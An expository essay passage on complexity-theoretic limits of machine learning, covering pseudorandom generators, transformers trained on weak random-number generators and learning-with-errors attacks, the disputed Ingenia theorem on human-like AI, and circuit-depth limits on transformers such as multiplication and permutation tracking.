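Fortnow represents a trained model as a probability distribution over strings whose probabilities can be computed efficiently. A language model fits this description, since multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Computing probabilities efficiently is a stronger requirement than generating samples efficiently. For example, it is easy to pick a random x and output f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. But a model that could efficiently compute the right next-token probabilities given f(x)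 could be used to find x, and so invert f.

The weights count as "advice" in this framework, meaning extra information that helps with inputs of a given length. The time taken to obtain advice doesn't count, so training can take months even though the model must answer in seconds or minutes. Fortnow estimates that a leading model has about a trillion weights for an input of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is within a polynomial of the input length. Written reasoning provides the successive steps that a single pass lacks. Running code provides them more directly. For example, a model that is bad at multiplying large numbers can write a program to do it. The model also gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so no string's probability becomes unmanageably small.

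Fortnow's main theorem is about a model trained on the output of a secure generator, with a fresh random key for each string. If the model fits this output at least as well as the uniform distribution, which gives every string the same probability, the model must be almost uniform.

The proof follows the model's training loss. For a string x with probability μ(x), the loss is

log₂(1/μ(x)),

which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode x with a code designed for that model. Under the uniform distribution, every string of n bits has a loss of exactly n. By assumption, the model's average loss on generated strings is at most n. Its average loss on truly random strings must be almost the same, or the loss would be an efficient test that breaks the generator. But no model can have an average loss below n on truly random strings, and only the uniform distribution achieves n exactly. The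 model's average is therefore extremely close to n, which means the model is almost uniform.

An efficient model misses nearly all of the structure in a pseudorandom string. With unlimited computation, 128 bits would be enough to encode a million-bit string produced from a 128-bit key, but the best efficient model needs about a million bits.

No choice of weights would help with this task, so the theorem describes a limit on what efficient models can represent. If the key is always the same, however, weights that contained it could decode messages perfectly, but an efficient training procedure that found them would break the cipher. Fortnow lists this as a remaining puzzle, because his framework concerns the best-fitting model and doesn't explain how training could find it. The theorem also doesn't explain why so much of translation or protein folding turned out to be computable, although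 it does explain how a model can be useful without computing everything.

### A small generator worked by hand

Many programs use faster generators that are not secure. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the previous one by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is

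1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

after which it repeats. It contains every number from 0 to 15 once and looks fairly disordered. But odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two digits repeat every four steps and the last three every eight. Each number is also 4 more, modulo 16, than the one four places earlier. A predictor that notices this doesn't need to know a or c.

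Someone who knows m can do better with algebra. Subtracting neighbouring numbers removes c, so 11 − 8 = a(8 − 1), or 7a = 3 modulo 16. The only solution is a = 5, which gives c = 8 − 5 = 3. Three numbers are enough to predict the rest of the sequence.

### Transformers trained on weak generators

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers to predict such sequences. For each modulus from 2^16 to 2^32, they used about a million training sequences of 512 numbers, each with its own multiplier a and increment c. They tested the models on multipliers and increments not used in training. At 2^20, every training run they showed reached 100% accuracy once the model had seen enough of the sequence. At 2^32, only one run in five reached 100% and stayed there.

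The networks used the repeating digits. In a one-layer transformer trained with m = 2,048, accuracy rose in steps as the model reached positions 2, 4, 8 and so on in the sequence. For each prediction, the network took the term that was the largest available power of two positions back, copied its low binary digits and used other earlier terms to work out the high ones. This method takes far more data than the algebra does. The number of terms needed for perfect prediction grew roughly as the fourth root of m, while three are always enough for someone who knows a modulus of this kind.

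Tao and colleagues also tested moduli that were absent from the training data. A six-layer model trained on 4.2 million sequences with 32,768 different moduli could predict sequences with new moduli up to 2^16, though in this test the researchers measured how much of a sequence the model needed to reach 60% accuracy.

Permuted congruential generators hide the pattern better. They keep the linear sequence as an internal state and output only part of it, after shifting and mixing its bits. Such a generator can pass a demanding set of statistical tests with a state of only 49 bits, compared with 88 for a linear generator. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on versions with states of up to 22 bits and again tested them on new multipliers and increments.

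| Modulus | Training sequences | Numbers seen before the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^18 | 1.0 million | 512 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| 2^20 | 4.2 million | 640 | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| 2^22 | 4.2 million | 1,279 | 92.6% | 0.05% |

The larger moduli required a curriculum, in which training starts from a model already trained on a smaller modulus. When Tao and Barkeshli trained a model on the 2^20 generator from random weights, it reached only 4% accuracy within 75,000 steps. The curriculum removed this long plateau, which resembles the ones seen with parity.

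To exceed 90% accuracy, the models needed to see about ½√m numbers from a sequence. This requirement grows exponentially with the size of the state, doubling with every two extra bits. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, has a 128-bit state. If the same trend held, a transformer would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs.

That wouldn't make NumPy's generator secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers its internal state from 64 outputs, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack assumes that the multiplier is known, whereas the transformers had to predict sequences with new multipliers. Even so, other methods may predict a sequence that is far too hard for these transformers, so their failure would be weak evidence that no efficient learner could succeed.

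### Learned attacks on real ciphers

Researchers have also trained transformers to attack "learning with errors", a problem whose difficulty protects several ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. It resembles noisy parity, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number q. Each example contains n random numbers and the result of multiplying each by a corresponding secret number, adding up the products and then adding a small random error. The attacker has to recover the n secret numbers.

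Learned attacks have progressed on sparse secrets, in which most of the numbers are zero. The first, in 2022, recovered secrets of at most 128 numbers, three of them non-zero, which exhaustive search could also have found. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) reported the first learned recovery of a secret with 1,024 numbers, though a very sparse one. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, recovered secrets with 75 non-zero numbers out of 512 when q was about 2^41. When q was about 2^28, which makes the problem harder, they recovered secrets with only 12 non-zero numbers.

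Conventional algorithms did much of this work. Alfarano and colleagues used about 42 million processor hours to simplify the examples before training. The attack then recovered at most eight non-zero numbers in the part of the secret that remained hard after this step.

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks that recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero numbers at the sizes used by Kyber, the scheme on which the United States based its encryption standard ML-KEM. Most of the numbers in a real Kyber secret are non-zero, so these attacks remain far from breaking the standard.

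AI systems have weakened some cryptographic schemes in a different way, by finding new mathematics. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a structural weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the day after the disclosure.

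In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, also found by its models, for some of the problems behind ML-KEM. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the key sizes in use, it is also much slower than existing attacks. But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the cryptographers who reviewed the algorithm expect improvements soon, and that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in the structured problems ML-KEM relies on.

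These discoveries don't contradict the theorems, which establish only that learning is hard if the underlying problem is hard. But they show that an assumption about a particular cipher can be wrong, and that a machine can refute it. If a generator really is secure, the limit applies to every efficient learner, human or machine.

### How far natural data resemble a cipher

Natural data mostly fail the tests that a secure generator must pass. In English text, the letter q is almost always followed by u, and one such regularity in a cipher's output would be enough to break it. Goldblum and colleagues' compression of real labels is further evidence that natural data contain patterns. Cipher designers remove every partial pattern they can find, but there is no general reason to expect natural processes to do the same.

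Some parts of natural data may still be impossible for an efficient learner to predict. Fortnow describes the world as producing data through complex interactions of random and unpredictable events, but he does not measure how much of that data is as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom generator. Some text on the web certainly is, such as encrypted files and randomly generated passwords. A language model can do no better than assign equal probability to each possible character of a good password, but it can still learn the sentences around it.

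People also have difficulty telling by inspection which parts an efficient learner cannot predict. The output of a permuted generator looks patternless to a person, but small transformers learned to predict it. If every known method fails on some natural data, the data could be random or could follow a hidden rule. If the rule were hidden as well as a secure generator hides its key, an efficient learner could not distinguish the two cases.

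A cryptographic argument that some natural task cannot be learned therefore needs evidence that the task hides its structure in this way. Showing that the task belongs to a broad class containing ciphers is not enough. This also matters for van Rooij and colleagues' argument against human-like AI, which uses a similar hardness result.

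## Human behaviour: a claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

The cryptographic results show that some broad classes of rules are infeasible to learn, but not that any natural task is one of the hard cases. A group of cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists claims to have proved that learning human behaviour is one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and concludes that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that people mistake for a mind.

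They grant that cognition is a form of computation, and they want psychologists to keep using computational ideas to build theories. But they object to the inference that because a computer could reproduce human cognition in principle, engineers will inevitably build one that does so soon.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she needs, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Real engineers work under worse conditions, training on text scraped from the internet, so if the task is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, it should be at least as hard for them.

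Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s.
- D is the probability distribution that the examples come from.
- A is the algorithm that Dr. Ingenia is looking for. Its program, L_A, may be at most K bits long, where K represents the available memory.

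The algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, that rate is 1%. The extra term ε(n) only has to be at least 1 over some polynomial in n. With ε(n) = 1/n² and situations described in 1,000 bits, a success rate of 1.0001% would be enough.

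Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time either. It must find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(n), which can also be as small as 1 over a polynomial. These requirements are deliberately weak, because a proof that no method can meet them would also rule out meeting stricter ones. The proof also assumes that every candidate algorithm runs quickly, so any difficulty must come from finding the right one.

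### From a puzzle about programs to the Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. The solver can draw examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, and knows that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of at most k bits predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

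The solver has to decide which case it is. In the second case, the margin is only 1/2^100 when c = 1/2 and n = 10,000. Although the two cases are very different, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that distinguishing them is NP-hard, which had been an open question for three decades.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that if Dr. Ingenia had a method for AI-by-Learning, it would solve this puzzle too. They treat each x as a situation and each y as the only human-like behaviour in it, so there are two possible behaviours and chance is 50%. Their procedure sets K equal to k, runs the method on the examples, and tests the resulting program on fresh ones. Because the method may succeed only rarely, the procedure repeats this many times and keeps the best program. If δ(n) were one in a thousand, 5,000 runs would include a success more than 99% of the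 time.

If the best program clearly beats 50%, the answer is case 1, since no program of the permitted size could do that in case 2. If it doesn't, the answer is almost certainly case 2, since in case 1 the method would have found a better program. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would give an efficient method for an NP-hard problem. The authors call this result the Ingenia theorem. It depends on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, including ones that make random choices.

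The paper also uses the theorem to argue against building a mind in pieces. If engineers could efficiently model language, perception and reasoning separately, and then efficiently combine the parts, they could efficiently model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. So either modelling the parts or combining them must be intractable.

### An arbitrary distribution in place of human behaviour

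Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, accepts that the reduction works for some version of the problem but argues that this version isn't the one about people. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

His objection is that D stands for two different things. When the authors introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, they run Dr. Ingenia's method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution. A method that learns from human behaviour could fail completely on those examples, and the reduction would not work. The appendix to the original paper avoids this problem by requiring the method to work for every distribution. But with that requirement, AI-by-Learning is just the general problem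 of learning functions from examples, and computer scientists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are infeasible to learn.

Human behaviour and the situations in which it occurs have regularities that exclude most of the distributions the theorem has to cover. For example, photographs have the regular structure of natural images, and people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. Concluding from the theorem that human behaviour cannot be learned is like arguing that nobody can learn French from examples because no method can decipher every code.

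Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply if "human-like AI" were replaced by "image recognition on ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. It would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves cite the 2012 network as an example of how large a learned program can be.

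The proof doesn't refer to the breadth of human abilities, and its steps apply to any task that can be written as pairs of bit strings, including ImageNet. A defender therefore can't save it by arguing that ImageNet is a narrow task with images of limited size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex.

### The size limit on the program

The proof has another restriction, which comes from the limit K. In the "perfect" case of Hirahara's theorem, the correct rule is a linear function modulo 2, so y is the parity of some of the bits in x. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination quickly finds a rule that fits such examples, and that the NP-hard part is deciding whether a short program can express the rule.

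Writing down a parity takes n bits, one for each position to show whether it counts, plus a short fixed program that does the adding. If K is larger than that, Dr. Ingenia can run Gaussian elimination and store the result. There are only 2^n parities, so by the counting argument for learning from examples, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough for the result to predict new cases well. The hard instances in the theorem must therefore have a K no larger than about n, which means the entire artificial mind must fit into about as many bits as the description of a single situation.

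Real systems are very different. By Fortnow's estimates for a leading language model, the program would be more than ten thousand times longer than the input, even if each weight took only one bit. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia can always buy more memory, but the hardness result they rely on doesn't cover an engineer with that much.

Extending it would be difficult. In Hirahara's theorem, programs slightly longer than the limit also fail in the "chance" case, but nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner may output any rule that runs in polynomial time. Hirahara cites earlier work showing that a common type of reduction cannot prove this unless a large part of complexity theory is wrong. Cryptographic hardness doesn't require a size limit, so it could support a version of the Ingenia theorem with a realistic K. That version would need stronger assumptions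 and would still be about arbitrary distributions.

### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D only informally, as the behaviours that people may show in different situations. Guerzhoy observes that nobody can rigorously reduce a hard problem to a task that has no rigorous definition.

The original paper suggests one response. It stresses that human thought is general. A chess player can also wonder why her opponent left the room angrily, and later put the scene in a novel. The paper also says that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour might contain examples of nearly every function, including the hard ones, and D would be close to arbitrary after all.

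Guerzhoy doubts this for two reasons. First, people have limited working memory, so they usually carry out long computations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the learner sees the intermediate steps, and the task may become much easier, as it does with parity. Leaving those steps out makes the task artificial. His example is a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random string of the same length. No learner could predict someone's encrypted messages if the pads were missing from the data, but that isn't an interesting limit on human-like AI. Second, he questions whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, or close variants, and programs for those may already be in the training data.

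The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner whose bias suits the task may succeed where a blind search would be infeasible. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole image, and researchers believe this helps them learn from photographs.

The theorem can't hold for a single fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an algorithm for human-like behaviour exists, and they let Dr. Ingenia use any conceivable method. One such method ignores the examples and quickly prints that algorithm. Nobody knows how to write that program, but not knowing the right program doesn't make the problem intractable in the technical sense. To prove hardness, someone would have to specify a family of human-like distributions and show that no single feasible method works for all of them.

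Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on an earlier talk by van Rooij, states the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording does not rule out a learner with a suitable bias, although the more serious gap concerns the distribution of the data. In later work, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that "cannot scale", citing the 2024 paper.

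### The objection from evolution

Evolution produced human minds with limited time and material, so it seems to be a counterexample to the paper's broader claim that creating human-like cognition is intractable. It is not a counterexample to the Ingenia theorem itself, because evolution did not work from recordings of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy's dilemma, that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, is meant to make this claim hard to accept. Some people have accepted the second option. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that designing a general intelligence is intractable and that evolution succeeded through extraordinary luck. In a big enough universe, the lucky event would happen somewhere, and only planets where it happened would have anyone to notice. The post suggests the lucky step came between our chimpanzee-like ancestors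 and modern humans, after which natural selection quickly improved the rest of the brain.

Commenters objected that chimpanzees already show many human traits, and that complexity theory is a poor guide to reaching one fixed level of intelligence. The post's author conceded the related point that a problem can be exponentially hard in general while the human-level case remains feasible with available resources. This point also greatly weakens Guerzhoy's dilemma, since evolution needed to solve only one case.

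Three of the researchers behind the Ingenia theorem had already argued, in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), that evolution doesn't escape intractability. The paper examines three theories of how people make good decisions without impossible amounts of computation. In the first, the mind balances the quality of a decision against the computation needed to reach it. In the second, the mind has a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and in the third, it is divided into many specialised modules. All three depend on evolution having found a good arrangement of parts that each need little computation.

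Rich and colleagues formalise evolution as a search problem. The input is a set of situations, a set of possible actions and a score for how well each action works in each situation. The output is a mind of the required type whose average score reaches some threshold above zero, at an acceptable cost. They prove that this search is NP-hard for all three theories. The proofs start from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a given collection of three-member sets includes some that together cover every item exactly once. For the items 1 to 6, the sets {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} do so, but {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} don't.

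A mind that finds the best action by exhaustive search is easy to evolve, because the program for exhaustive search is short, but running that program takes too long. The theories that minds need little computation therefore only move the hard computation from thinking to evolution. Rich and colleagues add that evolution's randomness doesn't help, because random search is subject to the same limits on efficient computation.

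Rich and colleagues' result is a fair criticism of anyone who says only that "evolution solved it". But it has the same limitation as the Ingenia theorem, because it shows that no efficient process can find a good mind for every possible set of situations and scores, while evolution on Earth dealt with one environment. They come close to saying this when they speculate that the world may be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution, tending to present tasks that can be solved. They offer this as a direction for research, not as an explanation. If it is right, the same friendliness could help a machine that learns from the same world, and a worst-case theorem would give little guidance about how well the machine will do.

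### Testing the prediction

Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to find their conclusion hard to reconcile with the AI systems they use. They argue that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They say developers treat "better than the previous model" as if it meant "accurate", and that apparent human-likeness tends to disappear under stricter tests. They cite studies in which language models failed on less common features of language, and others in which impressive new abilities turned out to depend on how the researchers scored the answers.

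The cited failures are useful evidence about the systems concerned, but they don't show that those systems miss the theorem's standard, which requires doing only slightly better than chance. Suppose the situation is a written question and the behaviour is a reply of 100 characters. Nearly all strings of 100 characters are gibberish, so a random choice would almost never produce something a person might write. Language models routinely produce such replies, so on ordinary questions they far exceed the theorem's standard, even if a careful examiner can tell their answers from a person's.

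The paper also says that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this is compatible with a low error rate. There are 2^100 situations that can be described in 100 bits, and a system that handled 99% of them correctly would still be wrong in about 10^28. The paper's stronger claim, that the errors can't be kept small, follows from the theorem only if human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

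A more direct test is to train a model on human behaviour and see how well it predicts the behaviour of people outside its training data. Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a language model they trained further on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of those people better than existing cognitive models did. It also made useful predictions when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task, and on some new kinds of task.

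This is roughly Dr. Ingenia's procedure on a small scale, and it clearly beats chance. The test is still limited, because psychology experiments usually offer a few fixed options in a simple setting, while van Rooij and colleagues are concerned with abilities people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. The theorem is also about how the difficulty of learning grows with complexity, and it doesn't specify a level at which learning should start to fail, so success on simple experiments can't refute it.

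Treating such a model as a theory of the mind raises a different problem. Van Rooij and Guest warn that prediction is not explanation and that performing a task is not the same as having the underlying capacity. A model could predict choices well by using regularities that have nothing to do with how people make them, so accurate prediction alone doesn't explain human thought. But AI-by-Learning requires only behaviour that resembles a person's, so this criticism doesn't support the claim that such behaviour can't be learned.

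### The statement that is proved

If NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, then no efficient learning method works for every distribution of examples and every limit on program size. Such a method would have to reliably find a program within the limit that beats chance whenever a perfect one exists. In the 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy similarly describes the result as a proof that some functions cannot be learned even though a computer can efficiently generate examples of them.

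Nobody has proved that the distribution of human behaviour is one of those that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is also no proof that machine learning will inevitably produce human-level AI.

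## Multiplication and shuffling: how much a model can compute for each token

The Ingenia theorem assumes that the finished program runs quickly and concerns only how hard it is to find. Other sceptics focus on limits in the running program, since a transformer applies a fixed number of layers before each token. If a problem needs more successive operations than those layers perform, neither different weights nor more training data will help.

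For each token, a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel but only a little in sequence. Attention compares the current position with every earlier one, so a model that has read a million tokens makes a million comparisons at once. This design suits hardware with thousands of processors, which is why developers can train transformers on so much text.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists describe this trade-off with circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function of a few or many bits. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when processors are unlimited.

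TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes or, more generally, check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. For five bits, the first level of gates checks whether the number of ones is at least 1, at least 2 and so on, and whether it is at most 1, at most 2 and so on. The second level combines "at least 3" with "at most 3" to get "exactly 3", and does the same for 1 and 5. The third level is a single gate that outputs 1 if any of these holds. A million bits need many more gates but still only three levels.

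Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Their precision limit grows with the logarithm of the input length, which gives about enough bits to write down a position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and connects the pieces. Attention needs the threshold gates because it averages numbers from many positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the original result and its successors.

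If TC0 is smaller than P, then such a model cannot solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. For example, no transformer given an arbitrary grammar and a sentence could always decide correctly in one pass whether the grammar generates the sentence. Nearly everyone in the field believes that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a model may handle short ones perfectly well. It mainly concerns exact solutions, and it doesn't apply when the model reads back its own output, which every chatbot does. They suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limit could help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can represent.

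### Tracking five objects through a list of swaps

A simple shuffling task seems to lie just outside TC0. Five objects stand in a row, the input is a list of n swaps, and the task is to say which object ends up in a given position. For example, starting from ABCDE, swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA, and swapping 4 and 5 gives CEBAD.

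A person can do this with almost no memory, because they only need to remember the current ordering, which is one of 120. But applying the swaps one at a time takes n steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs. In the example, the first two swaps together send the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 5 to 2. The last two exchange 1 with 3 and 4 with 5. So A goes from position 1 to 5 and then to 4. Each round of pairing halves the list, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

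The number of rounds still grows, though slowly. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists in one pass. Tracking four or fewer objects is in TC0 because the algebra of their rearrangements is simpler.

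The theorem rules out a single network that works for lists of every length, but it doesn't imply that a leading model must fail on any list that fits in its input. A million swaps need twenty rounds, so a network with a hundred layers has enough room if each round takes no more than five layers. The theorem doesn't settle whether training would ever find the pairing method.

### Why multiplication needs less depth

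Multiplying two long numbers looks harder than following cups around a table, but multiplication is in TC0. Write the digits of the two factors as a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …, starting from the units. The school method adds up one column for each digit of the answer:

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k.

For 12 × 34, the column sums are s₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, s₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and s₂ = 1 × 3 = 3. The 10 leaves a 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 408. No digit product depends on any other, so a circuit can compute them all at once. Threshold gates can also add a long list of numbers, including the carries, in fixed depth.

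Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width can grow polynomially with the length of the input. Multiplication is in TC0, so depth doesn't prevent transformers from computing it, and a transformer that can't learn it has a training problem.

### Early failures at multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a standard example of the limits of language models. In its tests, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. With two four-digit numbers, accuracy fell to 4%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*.

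To rule out a simple lack of training, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. After training on sizes that included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit products, it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit products right. Training on problems with the working written out did not fix this, and neither did training long past the point where accuracy levelled off. The longer training was an attempt to produce grokking, and it cost $50,000 for the version without working.

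Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations seen in training instead of learning the general procedure. The partly correct answers gave some direct support for this. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first digit correlates strongly with the factors' first digits. The models learned both shortcuts. This is good evidence about GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, but failed training runs alone don't establish the paper's broader suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks.

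### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed how much depends on the training method. They trained three versions of GPT-2 Small, an already old model with 117 million weights, using about 808,000 examples per problem size. The first learned from questions and answers alone. The second learned to write out the partial products before answering. The third started like the second, but in each round of training the researchers deleted a few more tokens from the beginning of the working, until the model had to give the answer immediately.

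| Digits in each factor | Answers only | Steps written out | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The models in the first and last columns have the same architecture and do the same amount of computation per token. At nine digits, one is always wrong and the other is almost always right. GPT-2 Small can clearly multiply nine-digit numbers with the right weights, but ordinary training did not find them.

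When multiplying eleven-digit numbers, the model still had to write out some of the steps, although it kept an accuracy above 70% with enough steps removed to run four times as fast as the version that wrote out every step. Deng and colleagues also tested the model only on numbers of the same length as those it was trained on, so their result doesn't show that the method overcomes the failure Dziri and colleagues found on problems larger than those in training.

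### What ordinary training misses

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined small models to see what the successful ones had learned. They trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) from random weights on four-digit multiplication. With ordinary training, the models got under 1% of answers completely right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. When the intermediate steps were gradually removed during training, the models got 100% of answers right.

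The successful network combines digits in a tree-like structure. In the first layer, each attention head reads one digit from each factor, and the network stores information about their product at that position in the text. When the model outputs a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products required for that digit from earlier positions. For the hundreds digit, it gathers a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the products that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues could calculate the running total for each column, including the carry, from the successful network's internal numbers using a linear formula. The same formula worked much worse on the failed network.

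They also tracked how well the failed network learned each digit during training. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, which fits the shortcuts that Dziri and colleagues had found. It later learned the third-lowest digit, but never the remaining four, which depend on many products at once. The error on those four digits kept producing gradients, but these did not help the network learn them.

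Bai and colleagues made a small change to the training objective, also penalising the network for failing to predict the running total of each column. The network then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. This change resembles the intermediate labels that make large parities easy to learn, because in both cases a person who knows the method chooses what the network should compute along the way.

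Ordinary training on multiplication is inefficient and gets stuck easily, but it can work. Bai and colleagues say that scale does not help, because a network with 12 layers and 8 heads also stayed under 1%, but their training set of about 81,000 problems was too small to support such a general claim. Deng and colleagues used about ten times as many problems, and their model reached 29% on the same task without intermediate steps. They also quote results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, in which a version with 2 billion weights got 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit products right without steps.

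*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the format of the problem. Long multiplication on paper uses a two-dimensional layout in which each step involves only neighbouring digits. Writing the problem as a single line of text separates those digits, so the network must learn long-distance connections. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, an architecture that repeats a local rule can multiply with 321 parameters. The designer supplied most of the method, so the result is little evidence of what a general learner would discover. But it suggests that the difficulty comes from a poor match between the task and a transformer's inductive bias.

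### Composing two facts

A different argument concerns questions that combine two pieces of information. If a text gives everyone's father and birth date, finding the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father takes two lookups, first in a table of fathers, f, and then in a table of birth dates, g. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably when the tables are large enough.

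Their proof uses communication complexity, which counts the bits that people must exchange to solve a problem together. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and describes the problem as a game. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows whom the question is about. Faye and Grace may each send a message to Xavier, who has to give the answer. Grace doesn't know which value of g he will need, so she has to describe nearly all of them. If g assigns one of n values to each of n people, that takes about n log₂ n bits, or roughly 10,000 bits for a thousand people. An attention layer can bring only a limited number of bits to the position where the model answers, so it fails when n is large enough.

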